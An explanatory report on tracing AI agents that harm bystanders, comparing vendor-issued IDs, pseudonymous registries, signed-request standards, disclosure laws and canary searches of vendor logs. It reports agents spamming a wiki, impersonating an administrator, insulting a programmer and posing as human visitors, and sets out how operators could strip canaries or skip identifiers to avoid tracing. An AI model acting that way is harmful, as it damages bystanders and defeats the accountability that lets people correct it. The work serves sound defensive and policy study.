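An ID is only useful if it is genuine. Chan and colleagues propose encrypted connections to guard against someone altering an ID in transit, and the vendor's digital signature to guard against someone inventing an ID and attributing it to a well-known vendor. Someone could also attach a real ID to a different agent, so they suggest binding the ID to the particular output, much as the C2PA standard binds statements about origin to a piece of content. These measures don't ensure that the information an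 ID provides is correct. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card, so a genuine ID could have linked to an outdated description.

Operators have little reason to give their agents IDs that help others complain about them, so the demand has to come from governments that want to investigate fraud or services that want to keep out abusive agents. Either could, for example, require IDs for large payments or let agents that show one skip the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Chan and colleagues compare this with the spread of website encryption, which site owners adopted partly because browsers warned visitors about unencrypted sites. A small wiki couldn't exert such pressure, because an agent loses almost nothing when the wiki turns it away. The wiki would benefit only if larger services had already made IDs routine.

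The scheme also works best when the vendor runs the whole agent. With a private harness such as OpenClaw, the vendor can return an ID with the model's answer, but the harness sends the request to the wiki and can leave the ID out. Chan and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, in which a user combines the outputs of two numbered instances in their own program and no vendor notices that a third system exists.

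### A registry and a different pseudonym for each counterparty

In the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design that starts from the responsible person instead of the session. It came out of a workshop where 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators discussed how to make agents accountable.

An operator would first register the agent with a third party and tie it to a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that can be sued. The agent would then receive pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, meaning that each counterparty sees a different one. The bird wiki might know the agent as K7 and an airline might know it as Q2, and neither could work out the owner's name or discover that K7 and Q2 are the same agent. The registry could do both because it holds the link between the identifiers and the owner.

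The wiki's operators can ignore the pseudonym, ask the registry only whether it exists, or ask for parts of an "agent profile". A standard profile would list the agent's models and software, the company that provides it, the person it acts for, and what that person has authorised it to do. Hadfield and colleagues propose that a neutral third party hold sensitive parts in escrow and release them only through due process of law after the agent has caused harm.

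They compare the pseudonym to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the authorities find a car's owner. The comparison holds for the lookup, but a car shows everyone the same plate, so people in two towns can establish that they saw the same car. Pairwise pseudonyms prevent this. The volunteers who found further sites after the DseWiki report did so by matching names and phrases, and under this design they could not have matched identifiers. Only the registry could notice that complaints from twenty small websites were about one agent, and the article does not give it that task. In Chan and colleagues' scheme, by contrast, a vendor that receives several reports about one ID investigates the agent and may shut it down.

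The article is also vague about how a registry would handle ordinary complaints. Hadfield and colleagues write that counterparties and third parties could trace an agent to a legal person by sending requests to the registry, but also that the escrow opens only in response to due process. A registry could reconcile the two by forwarding a complaint to the agent's owner without revealing the owner's name. That would be enough for many bystanders, so the option is worth including.

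Hadfield and colleagues consider it an advantage that their design needs no new law or public body and could start with existing standards, but this also means that joining would be voluntary. Governments have begun to consider registries too, though not mainly for bystanders' benefit. In the United States, the stated purpose of Senator Mark Warner's *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* is to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch services. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the bill, now S. 5051, would have the Federal Trade Commission register the providers of agents. A bystander could use such a register to find the company behind a product, but would still need that company to find the user.

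Estonia's bill would work more like a licence plate. People could register an "agent code" in a central database, where others could look up whom an agent acts for, according to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*. At first only private individuals could take part, with one agent each, and registration would be voluntary. The minister responsible, Liina Vahtras, admits that her ministry doesn't yet know what the technical solution will be.

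### A chain of records in an Internet-Draft

Chris Hood of the company Nomotic proposes building identification into the protocol that agents use to communicate. In *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)*, Hood (2026) argues that agents' requests look just like people's over HTTP, the ordinary web protocol. AGTP would be a separate protocol for agents, and *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) sets out its identifiers.

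Each agent starts with a signed founding document, the "Agent Genesis". Its Agent-ID is a 64-character hash of this document, so the ID changes if anyone alters the text. The document also names an owner, who has an Owner-ID. Every request must carry both IDs, and a server must reject any request that gives only the Agent-ID. Hood explains that the Agent-ID shows what acted and the Owner-ID shows who is responsible. Further numbers identify the session, the task, the request, the response, the action, and the check that authorised it.

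An agent that answers a request signs a record containing these numbers and links it to its previous record. If *s*ₙ is the agent's *n*th signed record, its Audit-ID is

*a*ₙ = SHA-256(*s*ₙ), where *s*ₙ contains *a*ₙ₋₁.

The first record contains 64 zeros in place of an earlier Audit-ID. If someone changes record 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 6, and anyone who checks the chain will see the mismatch. When an action depends on something another agent did, the record also refers to the other agent's record, so an investigator can trace the action from one agent to the next.

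The chain protects only records that exist. If an agent edits the bird wiki over ordinary HTTP, it adds no record, and the chain still looks complete. The signed records also come with responses, so they suit an agent that sells something or answers questions better than one that visits a website uninvited. Even if the wiki supported AGTP, its owner would receive the agent's Agent-ID and Owner-ID, but her own server would have to produce the signed record.

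Hood's text is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. It is not an IETF standard, and no IETF working group has adopted it. The version that Hood posted on 1 June 2026 belongs to no publication stream and expires on 3 December unless he renews it. A broader proposal for IETF work on tracing agents has also had a slow start. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for a preliminary session on the subject, and the IETF declined the request in July. A session under that name did take place at the IETF's later meeting in San Francisco, according to Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

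### Following one identifier from the bird wiki

Suppose the agent on the bird wiki has an entry in a registry of the kind Hadfield and colleagues describe, and the wiki's software saved the agent's pseudonym with each of the three hundred edits. The wiki's owner wants the edits to stop and wants to know why they happened. She may also want compensation for her lost weekend.

| What she wants to know or obtain | Whom she asks | Who may refuse | What comes back |
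|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the pseudonym is genuine | The registry | The registry, though it has little reason to | Yes or no |
| Which model and product the agent uses | The registry, for part of the agent's profile | The operator, if the agent's settings don't permit the query | The names of the model and the provider |
| An end to the edits | The provider or the model's vendor | Either, by not replying | A suspension, a promise or silence |
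| Who is responsible | The escrow, through a court or a similar procedure | The court, or a registry outside its reach | The name of a person or company |
| What the agent's instructions were | The operator or, through legal process, the vendor | The operator, and a vendor without a legal order | Instructions and logs, if they still exist |

The wiki's owner learns the model's name quite early, which is useful. A registry could give that name to anybody who presents a valid pseudonym, without asking the operator's permission, because it doesn't expose the operator. The operator's name is much harder to get. Few volunteers will go to court over spam on a wiki, and a court might reasonably decide that three hundred unwanted pages don't justify exposing someone.

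If the agent had one of Chan and colleagues' IDs, the harmed bystander could write directly to the vendor, which could look up the session, stop it and notify the user without telling her who the user is. Chan and colleagues concede that vendors might not respond. In that case, the ID would help her only by showing her whom to criticise.

Under Hood's draft, a harmed bystander would take the Agent-ID and Owner-ID to the "governance platform" that issued the agent's founding document. The platform should return an identity document for each, but it may have replaced a private owner's name with a pseudonym. Hood's first version also leaves the format of the owner's document undefined, so the document might not include an address she could write to. If she also had an Audit-ID, she could send an INSPECT command to the agent's server, receive the signed record and recompute its hash to check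 that it was the right one. But that server may belong to the operator, who can switch it off. The platform keeps the records of any checks that authorised the action, but without regulatory authority she would see only redacted versions.

### Where the designs break down

An agent that carries no identifier defeats all three designs, and an operator who plans to harass someone is unlikely to register first. A reader commenting on AI Frontiers raised this objection to Hadfield and colleagues' registry, which assumes that agents will present their credentials. The objection is right about deliberate attackers, but many of the incidents of 2026 were not planned. OpenAI didn't intend to fill a German wiki with notes, and if its network had attached an identifier to every outgoing request, the moderator might have known whom to contact in June. The identifier would have to come from the network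 or the harness, because an agent that impersonates an administrator can't be trusted to identify itself. Requests that reached the wiki by another route, such as Tor, might still have lacked one.

Copying is a problem because a false identifier points to an innocent person. Digital signatures prevent crude forgeries, and cryptographically signed web requests can show who controls the key behind a visit. But Hood acknowledges that someone who steals the key could produce valid-looking records, and that the chain offers no protection against this. The platform has to revoke the agent's identity. Verifiers should then distrust its new records, but earlier ones remain valid, so any records the thief made before the revocation would count as the owner's. This would probably happen often, given how many OpenClaw users have left their credentials open to the internet. Chan and colleagues warn that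 relying too much on IDs could lead to accusations against people without the means to defend themselves, and that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

When an agent creates other agents, the question is whether its label passes down to them. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent starts several sub-agents with different vendors and has them make fraudulent phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, the IDs link back to the original agent, and the police follow the links to the user after obtaining any warrants they need. Chan and colleagues conservatively estimate that investigators could trace the user without the IDs, but that the IDs would save time. A user can also easily break the links by copying one instance's text by hand into a new one. More invasive measures, such as comparing what a customer types into different sessions, would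 catch some of this copying. Hadfield and colleagues say a protocol must keep track of agents that split, copy themselves or merge, and must work for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds, but they don't explain how.

A registry is only as reliable as its check on whoever registers. By default, AGTP ties an agent's identity to control of an internet domain, as Hood explains in a companion draft. This proves that someone controls the domain, but the name they registered it under may be false. Estonia could do better because its residents already have secure digital identities. But Arne Ansper of Cybernetica, a company that helped build the country's e-government, told ERR News that registration achieves nothing unless the agent also gets a strong means of authentication. Without it, a site couldn't tell whether a visitor was the registered agent, even if the agent's database entry was accurate.

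Even a truthful registration can fail to identify a responsible person. Hadfield and colleagues warn that people might escape liability by using companies that humans would own but only agents would run, an idea before Argentina's Congress in 2026. If such a company could register its own agents, a bystander who completed every lookup might find only the name of a firm with no employees and no money. A registry could prevent this by requiring a human contact for every entry.

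Vendor-issued identifiers are hardest to apply to open-weight models, because an operator who runs the model at home has no vendor. Chan and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites automatically. This would keep such operators from being locked out, but an automatic certificate doesn't establish who they are. A registry of responsible persons works better, since an operator can register an agent whatever model it runs on. However, the operator would supply the model's name in the profile, and no vendor's logs could confirm it.

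### Privacy against accountability

Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, worries that identifiers introduced to build trust in agents would let companies connect what a person does in different places, much as tracking cookies have done on the web. In her example, an agent's visits to several airline websites show that its user wants to travel. The agent's instructions might also show that the user has a particular medical condition, a limited budget, and a job interview to keep secret from their current employer, though no single company needs to know all of this.

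Chan and colleagues share the concern. They add that services might rank users by the data attached to their agents, and that governments could force vendors to reveal who is behind an agent. Hood's chain intentionally links every action to one agent and every agent to one owner. He accepts that anyone with enough of the records could build a profile of the owner's behaviour. He would let owners use pseudonyms or keep several identities.

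Pairwise pseudonyms best address Flanagan's particular worry. The airline and the employer see different strings, so they can't combine their records by comparing identifiers. They might still combine them by comparing times and details, which can identify a user without any name, as Chan and colleagues point out.

Pseudonyms offer less protection against the registry itself. Whenever a website checks whether a pseudonym exists, the registry can learn that the agent has been there. It would soon have a list of the sites that each person's agents visit, which a thief or an intrusive government would find more valuable than any one site's records. Hadfield and colleagues want limits on what anyone collects, clear rules on its use, and escrow for the sensitive parts. These precautions are sensible, but their value depends on the country, because due process gives little protection where the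 courts do what the police ask.

A rule could require identifiers only of companies and public bodies, which have less claim to privacy than private individuals. That would cover OpenAI's test agents but probably not MJ Rathbun, which its operator described as a social experiment. MJ Rathbun's victim needed an answer as much as any wiki owner would.

The main disagreement is over how easily a registry should disclose the owner's name. If a simple complaint is enough, people will pretend to be victims in order to unmask someone they dislike. A registry that answered everyone would have made Shambaugh's restraint about the operator's location pointless. But requiring a court order would make the registry of little use to people with small losses. Most bystanders mainly need the agent to stop and the developer to learn what it did. A registry that forwards messages and discloses the model could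 provide both without revealing the owner's name. Similarly, Flanagan notes that a service can often establish that an agent has authority to act without knowing who granted it. It seems right to disclose the name only in cases of serious harm and make everything else easy to obtain.

### Refusing agents without identifiers

The remaining gap is agents that show no identifier. The obvious remedy is to refuse them service, which some proposals would require or allow. AGTP servers would have to reject requests without an Owner-ID. According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, Warner's draft bill would let large platforms block unregistered agents. They could block a registered agent only if it repeatedly enabled malicious activity or its user withdrew consent. A World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) group that works on digital credentials has gone further and banned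 all non-human agents from its mailing list, so that every message has an individual behind it, according to W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026).

Such a rule works only if the service can tell agents from people. An agent without an identifier can pose as a human visitor, and some agents in Staufer and colleagues' index already look like human visitors. To enforce the rule, the site would have to ask everyone to prove they are human. Puzzles are no longer reliable proof because software has become good at solving them. Stronger proof may require an identity document or a credential derived from one, and visitors then have to trust the issuer not to reveal who is visiting.

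Much of the burden would fall on people who have done nothing wrong. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge the friction for humans who must prove that they aren't agents. It could deter someone who edits an article about their own illness or asks for help under a false name. Flanagan mentions people who use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. A site that bans unidentified agents would shut them out if they lack an accepted identifier.

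In June 2026, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Because the company couldn't verify nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Websites that try to exclude agents without being able to recognise them could also exclude too many people, though most would not go as far as Anthropic did.

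Chan and colleagues recommend that services slow down agents without an ID instead of refusing them, so that these agents can't do much damage at once. This is a better compromise, but it depends on what the service counts. The DseWiki agents spread their posts over so many names that a limit of five edits per account might have let most of the posts through. A single limit shared by all unidentified newcomers would have stopped the posts, but it would also have kept out any human newcomer who arrived that week.

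Chan and colleagues, like Hadfield and colleagues, would ask for identifiers first where agents can do the most harm. Their examples include large payments, bank accounts, messages to people, and the rental of AI chips. A bank already knows its customers, so it can demand an agent's identifier without taking away anyone's anonymity. The bird wiki, however, depends on strangers who correct a page once and never return. Its owner would probably do better to hold edits from unidentified newcomers until someone reviews them, and to publish edits from agents with a valid identifier immediately. This would take some of her time and wouldn't tell her who had sent the three hundred pages, but birdwatchers wouldn't have to prove who they are.

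## Signed requests and rules on saying that a machine is acting

The owner of the bird wiki can't yet count on visitors to carry any of these identifiers, so she has to start with what software sends today. Every request comes from a network address and usually includes a user-agent string, a line of text in which the visiting software describes itself. The search crawler that OpenAI documents sends a string that begins like Chrome's on a Mac and ends with the crawler's name, OAI-SearchBot, and a link to a page about it, so anyone who finds the string in a server log knows which company to ask.

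But any program can send the same user-agent string, and a misleading one can have an innocent explanation. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains that an agent working through a Chromium browser may present itself as Chromium so that websites display properly. When Willison looked at a request from ChatGPT agent in August 2025, the user-agent string named Chrome, and only a separate header mentioned ChatGPT.

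Network addresses are harder to fake, but they often identify only a cloud company, as on the bird wiki. Even if a company that rents machines there publishes the addresses its agent uses, there is little proof that it is the one renting them. Meunier and Major add that dedicated addresses are expensive and may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

### How a website checks a signature

According to the charter in IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, a working group is to standardise ways for automated visitors to prove which company or product they belong to. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google wrote the group's draft on signatures. In their design, the agent's service keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can make a signature, which anyone can check with the public key.

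Suppose ChatGPT agent requests a page from the bird wiki:

1. OpenAI's service signs parts of the request and adds three headers. One contains the signature. Another lists what the signature covers, when it expires and which key made it. The third, Signature-Agent, gives the web address where OpenAI publishes its public keys.
2. The wiki's server fetches the keys from that address, unless it has saved them from an earlier visit.
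3. It picks the right key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, somebody with a key that OpenAI publishes signed the request.

A service in front of the owner's site can do the checking, so she doesn't have to program it herself. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says the major bot-detection services and content delivery networks support the protocol.

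A valid signature is limited evidence because it need not cover much of the request. The draft requires it to cover only the name of the website and the address of the keys. Anyone who observes such a request could reuse its signature on the same site, with a different page and different text, until the signature expires. Meunier and Major therefore recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours and encourage agents to sign more of the request. The signature that Willison found lasted one hour and also covered the page requested and the type of request.

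The signature did not cover the body of the request, which normally contains the text of a wiki edit. The draft doesn't require agents to sign the body, because most automated visitors only fetch pages and agents would have to compute a digest of the contents before sending each request. An agent can still choose to sign such a digest. Without it, a signed edit would show the wiki's owner that ChatGPT's service had contacted her site, but she couldn't use the signature to prove to anyone else what the edit said. To verify the signature later, she would also have to save the signature headers, which ordinary server logs often omit, and a copy of the public key, because companies replace their keys.

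### Whom a signature identifies

The signature identifies whoever controls the web address that hosts the keys. In practice this is a vendor or one of its products, not the individual operator. The charter rules out authenticating the end user, and Meunier and Major write that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent". They warn that websites could use a key tied to one person to track them, and suggest keys that represent a company, a role or an automated service. Unlike the registries that identify a person, this design doesn't require anyone to link a visit to a person.

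The result is easy to misread. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI under "Operator" but classifies the agent's access as "Intermediary", which means that end users can control what it does. All those users' requests lead to the same key directory at OpenAI, so the wiki's owner would know which vendor to contact but not who had sent the agent to her site.

A signed request may not show which of a company's products sent it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* gives a ChatGPT domain for that browser's signatures, and Cloudflare lists the same domain for ChatGPT agent. Meunier and Major recommend that a company use separate keys and directories for agents it wants others to tell apart. The required headers also have no place for the model's name.

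An operator with a private harness such as OpenClaw could publish a key on their own domain and sign requests with it. The bystander would then learn the domain and might find a name there. But the operator can abandon the domain and set up another, or not sign at all. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest visitors that want websites to recognise them. They also caution that a missing signature isn't evidence of anything, since most requests from people and programs alike are unsigned.

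Jonathan Hoyland raised the risk of impersonation early in the group's discussions, objecting at its November 2025 meeting that anyone can host somebody else's public key at their own address (IETF, 2025, minutes). The September draft largely deals with this by making the signature cover the address of the keys. Someone who copies OpenAI's public key to another site still can't sign with it, and can't relabel OpenAI's signed requests as their own without invalidating the signature. A lookalike domain is a more practical trick, because its owner can publish a new key and sign correctly, and a hurried volunteer may not notice that the name is slightly wrong.

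### A published record with a contact address

A bystander who has found the right company still needs a way to contact it. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a "Signature Agent Card", a file that the agent's service publishes about itself. It can contain the agent's name, a link to a description, the purpose of its visits, the expected number of requests, and whether a user or an automatic process starts them. A "contacts" field lists reliable ways to reach the service, typically email addresses.

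The contacts field would probably be the most useful part of the scheme for the wiki's owner. But it is optional, like nearly everything on the card, and the draft doesn't require anyone to answer. The card also contains only the service's own claims, which Guerreiro and colleagues tell websites not to treat as verified behaviour. An agent whose card states a limit of one request per second may send a hundred. The contact address may well belong to a support desk for website owners whose firewalls block the agent. The draft's example is a "bot-support" mailbox, whose staff may not know what to do with a complaint about three hundred pages on hospital spending.

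### Status and deployment

Neither draft is a standard. The working group took over the signature draft on 1 September 2026, according to the history page for IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Under its charter, the group should have sent a finished specification for approval in April. The draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless its authors renew it. It builds on RFC 9421, a general method for signing web requests that has been a published standard since February 2024. The card is at an earlier stage. Its 27 October 2026 version is an individual proposal, and several parts, including the test examples, still read "TODO".

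The group has not settled how much a website should learn about its visitors. In November 2025, Eric Rescorla and others asked it to define the problem and the use cases first. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, have since proposed a system that would let websites separate wanted from unwanted bots and limit their requests without tying a request to a specific sender. The IETF (2026) agenda for the group's July meeting allotted 40 minutes to each proposal. Anonymous authentication would protect users' privacy better and could have slowed the flood of pages on the bird wiki. But the signature draft is clearly preferable for attribution, because anonymous authentication would leave a bystander with nobody to write to.

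Some vendors began signing requests before the standard was finished. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index that signed its requests. OpenAI now also documents signatures for ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser. Google's *Changelog* dates its documentation of signatures to 4 May 2026, about six weeks after the company introduced the Google-Agent user-agent string. Google signs only some of that agent's requests, so a missing signature doesn't show that a visitor calling itself Google-Agent is an impostor. Search Engine Journal quotes Google's advice that websites should keep checking network addresses and user-agent strings while it experiments with signing.

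Wider adoption would still miss many of the ways agents reach bystanders. The charter covers visits to websites meant for people. It excludes email, which doesn't travel over HTTP, and interfaces meant for programs, through which an agent can post to a code host or a social network. When an agent insults someone through the ordinary website, only the platform receives the signature, so the person insulted depends on the platform to pass on what it knows.

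### What agents disclose by default

A much simpler remedy would be for the agent to say that it is an AI. The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, is the best survey of whether agents do this. Staufer and colleagues chose 30 agents from 95 candidates. Each acts with some independence, handles general tasks, can be set up without programming skills, and has a large audience or an important company behind it. Twelve are chat applications, five work mainly through a browser, and thirteen automate work inside businesses. The sample covers products available to the public by 31 December 2025 and leaves out internal systems, so it doesn't cover test agents like those on DseWiki.

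Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and at least one other researcher checked each entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but they sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The researchers ran no experiments on how the agents behave.

| Practice the researchers looked for | Agents, out of 30 |
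|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing AI status by default to users or third parties | 21 |
| Support for watermarks in generated media | 3 |
| Stable, published user-agent strings and network addresses | 7 |
| User-agent strings like Chrome's, with residential or local addresses | 6 |
| Cryptographically signed requests | 1 |
| No clear public statement on how the agent behaves towards websites | 16 |

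The figure of 21 counts agents whose makers haven't documented that they identify themselves as AI. Some of these agents may do so anyway, and the other nine may not always tell bystanders. The question also grouped users with third parties, but a notice in the product's own chat window reaches only the customer, who already knows, and not the person who receives the agent's email. The count is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents conceal that they are AI, but it does show that bystanders can seldom look up what to expect.

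Staufer and colleagues found that vendors of business agents generally leave disclosure to their customers. This is understandable, since the customer decides whom the agent writes to, but it means that the same product may be disclosed as a machine at one firm and not at another. Other companies have commercial reasons to make their agents look like human visitors. Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Perplexity argues that its assistants work just like a human assistant and so may ignore robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors to a website should leave alone. Amazon threatened to sue because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself, but the owner of a bird wiki is hardly in a position to do that.

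### Duties under EU and Californian law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure and divides the duties between providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed and supply it under their own name, and deployers, who use it. Someone who uses an agent only for personal, non-professional purposes doesn't count as a deployer. California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower and applies to the person who uses the bot.

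| Rule | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people | Those people | That they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious |
| Article 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Anyone able to read the mark | That the content is artificial, through a machine-readable mark |
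| Article 50(4), on text | Deployers who publish generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Readers | That the text is artificial, unless a human reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility |
| California's bot law | People who use a bot to mislead others about its artificial identity and deceive them, to promote a sale or influence a vote | The person in California whom the bot contacts | That it is a bot |

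The Omnibus amendments of July 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but not the basic duty to inform people, which has applied since 2 August. They also gave providers of generative systems already on the market a few extra months to add the machine-readable marks. The last known edits on DseWiki date from 2 July, a month before the duty to inform people took effect.

Article 50(1)'s protection of bystanders depends on what counts as direct interaction. An agent that emails the owner of the bird wiki and answers her replies is plainly interacting with her. The case is weaker for an agent that only creates pages, even though she has to read and delete them. The provider might also argue that an account called DataHelper2 falls under the exception for systems that are obviously machines. That exception depends on what a reasonably well-informed and observant person would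 notice, which may differ between a retired birdwatcher and a programmer.

It is also unclear who must comply when an operator builds an agent at home. The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source software doesn't extend to systems covered by Article 50, so the people who supply a harness may have duties as providers. But they can only set the defaults, and the operator can delete a standing instruction to disclose. The deployer's duties don't apply to an operator who is a hobbyist. Had the rule applied in February, it might not have covered MJ Rathbun's operator.

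California's law would cover few of the incidents described so far. It applies only when a user intends to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message that promotes a sale or influences a vote. The bird wiki pages don't promote a sale or influence a vote, and neither does an insulting blog post about a programmer, unless it also advertises something. The law also defines a bot as an account where all or nearly all of the actions are not the work of a person, which may exclude an agent that shares its owner's account. A user who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

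Neither rule requires anyone to name the model, the vendor or the operator. Under Article 50, the provider can meet the duty to inform people by stating that they are dealing with an AI system. The mark on generated content has to show that a machine produced it, but not which one. The exception for reviewed text requires a person or company to hold editorial responsibility, but the text doesn't have to name them.

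### An agent that admits to being an AI and names nobody

Suppose the agent on the bird wiki writes to the owner: "Hello, I am an AI agent. I have added some pages to your site." It signs only as DataHelper. The message meets Article 50(1)'s requirement to tell her that she is dealing with an AI, and it would protect the agent's user under California's law. She also doesn't have to wonder, as Shambaugh might have, whether an obsessive human is behind it.

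But she had probably guessed as much from three hundred pages in a day. She still doesn't know which developer's model wrote them, which vendor could find the account, or who could switch the agent off. She can ask the agent, but it may not have the answers or may make them up, and she can't check them independently. The Wikipedia editors who wanted to know about Bryan were in the same position.

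If the agent ran on a service that signs its requests, the signature on its edits would give her the vendor's domain, and a published card might add an email address. She could then send the vendor the time of each edit and ask it to find the session, but she would have to rely on it to do so and to tell her anything about the result. If the agent ran on a private harness, its edits would probably be unsigned, and she would have only the name DataHelper.

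Lawmakers could close much of this gap by requiring the disclosure to include a working address that forwards messages to the operator. The operator could stay anonymous to the bystander, as with a registry that passes on complaints. Dishonest operators would give a false address or none, but her message would reach operators who hadn't noticed what their agents were doing.

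## Finding the responsible account in a model vendor's logs

When an agent gives no name or signature, its model vendor's log may be the only record that connects it to an account. Chocron and colleagues propose finding the right log entry with canaries, which are pieces of distinctive content that somebody places where the agent will read them and that the vendor can later look up.

### From an incident to an account in four steps

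The bystander would not run the search. They would report the incident to an authority, which could be a police force, a platform's abuse team, a hosting company or another accountable body whose requests vendors accept. The procedure then has four steps:

1. The authority places canaries in something the agent will read, such as a reply to its email or a page it keeps visiting.
2. It notes when the agent read them and sends the canaries to every participating vendor, together with a short time window around that moment. The window allows for delays and for clocks that disagree.
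3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in the window and scores them by how many of the canaries reached the model.
4. The vendor obtains a ranked list of candidates. It can warn or suspend an account holder itself, or pass the candidates to the authority for an investigation or legal process.

The authority never sees the text of unrelated sessions, because the vendor searches its own logs. The protocol's main advantage over identifiers and signatures is that the operator doesn't have to register the agent or attach anything to its requests.

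If an agent answers messages, the authority can write to it. An agent that chooses its own targets is harder to reach, because the authority has to guess where it will go next, leave canaries there and have a way to record the visit. Guessing is easier if the agent keeps returning to one site than if it only seems to prefer a certain kind of organisation. The bird wiki is an easy case because DataHelper was back by evening. The wiki's hosting company could leave a message on that account's user page, and the server log would show the minute when the agent fetched it.

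### Exact strings and recognisable properties

A lexical canary is an exact string. One of the paper's examples is RMA-7T4Q19, an invented reference code that would look normal in a customer support message. The vendor can find the string with an ordinary text search, but only if it reached the model intact. Speech recognition may mishear a code read aloud to a phone agent. A browsing agent may discard parts of a page, and a long-running agent may replace old messages with a summary. An operator who wants to hide can also have a second model reword everything before the agent's own model reads it.

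A semantic canary is a property of the content that survives such rewording, like the writer's mood, the topic or the layout of a page. The vendor detects it with a classifier, a program trained to recognise it. A single property can't identify anyone, because many people write angry messages, for example. The authority therefore draws up a list of *n* properties, secretly picks *k* at random and works all *k* into the content. A session counts as a match if the vendor's classifiers find at least *m* of the *k*.

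For conversations, the list contained 30 writing habits, including sustained analogies, Latin phrases and needlessly precise figures. There are 142,506 ways to pick five of them, so an operator who knows the whole list still doesn't know which five to remove. If the vendor requires three matches, the operator has to remove at least three of the chosen five (*k* − *m* + 1) to escape, and 28 of the 30 (*n* − *m* + 1) to be certain of escaping. Always removing the same 15 habits would work half the time, assuming that the classifiers make no mistakes.

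Chocron and colleagues also want each property to carry information that the agent needs, so that removing it disrupts the agent's task. This is plausible for web pages, since an agent looking for shops has to recognise a shop. It is less plausible for conversations, because a scammer's agent can remove the Latin phrases from its victim's messages and still ask for bank details.

### Tests on conversations, web pages and hacking exercises

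The researchers tested the protocol on synthetic, archived and laboratory data, without searching any commercial vendor's logs.

For the conversation tests, a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B, wrote 200,000 twelve-turn chats about everyday requests. For each canary, a language model rewrote one of the human's messages to show the chosen habit. The classifier used as input the internal activity of the model that processed the chat. The web tests used 10,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites, with added properties such as the features of a hobby site or a local business. In the cyber tests, an agent built on Qwen 3.5-9B tried to break into fifteen small practice websites and recover a hidden string from each.

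Searching for exact strings worked almost perfectly when nobody filtered the agent's input. It recovered every reference code from the conversations and every random identifier from the cyber sessions. When a second model filtered the website's content before it reached the agent, removing anything that looked like a tracking code, the string's placement mattered. Strings still reached the agent 90% of the time in file names and 87% of the time in visible text, but only 24% of the time in hidden page metadata. A canary should therefore look like something the agent needs. Filtering also reduced the share of exercises the agent solved from 46% to 27%, and to only 9% when the filter specifically looked for canaries. Chocron and colleagues still don't consider exact strings reliable against a determined operator, because rewording can remove the string while keeping the meaning.

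Each marked item contained five semantic canaries. The researchers required four matches for web pages and cyber sessions and three for conversations. The search found 96.4% of marked conversations, 96.4% of marked cyber sessions and 96.9% of marked web pages. It also wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked conversations, 3.6% of unmarked cyber sessions and 10.6% of unmarked web pages. A stricter rule reduces false matches but misses more of the right sessions. When the researchers required all five matches for web pages, the false-match rate fell to 2.0% and the share of marked pages found fell to 86.3%.

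Rewording hardly affected the results for web pages, which repeat their purpose in headings, menus and text. It affected cyber sessions more, and conversations most. A general paraphrase moderately lowered the detection rate for conversations, but when the rewriting model had the list and replaced every habit it recognised, the search found fewer than one in five marked conversations. More canaries help. With nine per conversation, this targeted rewriting also doubled the length of the messages and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them. That would hamper an agent booking a flight, but probably not one only sending insults.

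An operator who also knows *k* and *m* can defeat the search by discarding any input that shows at least *m* properties from the list. But in one of the tests, the operator would have to discard 84% of ordinary conversations, which few businesses or scammers could accept.

Several features of the tests probably make the semantic canaries look better than they are. One small model wrote all the conversations, and real people's messages vary more. The marked web pages and cyber sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, and the researchers ran no controls of equal length, so the classifiers may have succeeded partly because they had more to read. The false-match rate for cyber sessions comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, so a single error changes it by about 0.7 percentage points. The 96.4% detection rate comes from only 28 marked sessions, of which the classifier detected 27. The researchers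 also chose the cyber classifier's sensitivity after seeing how each setting performed, which they disclose.

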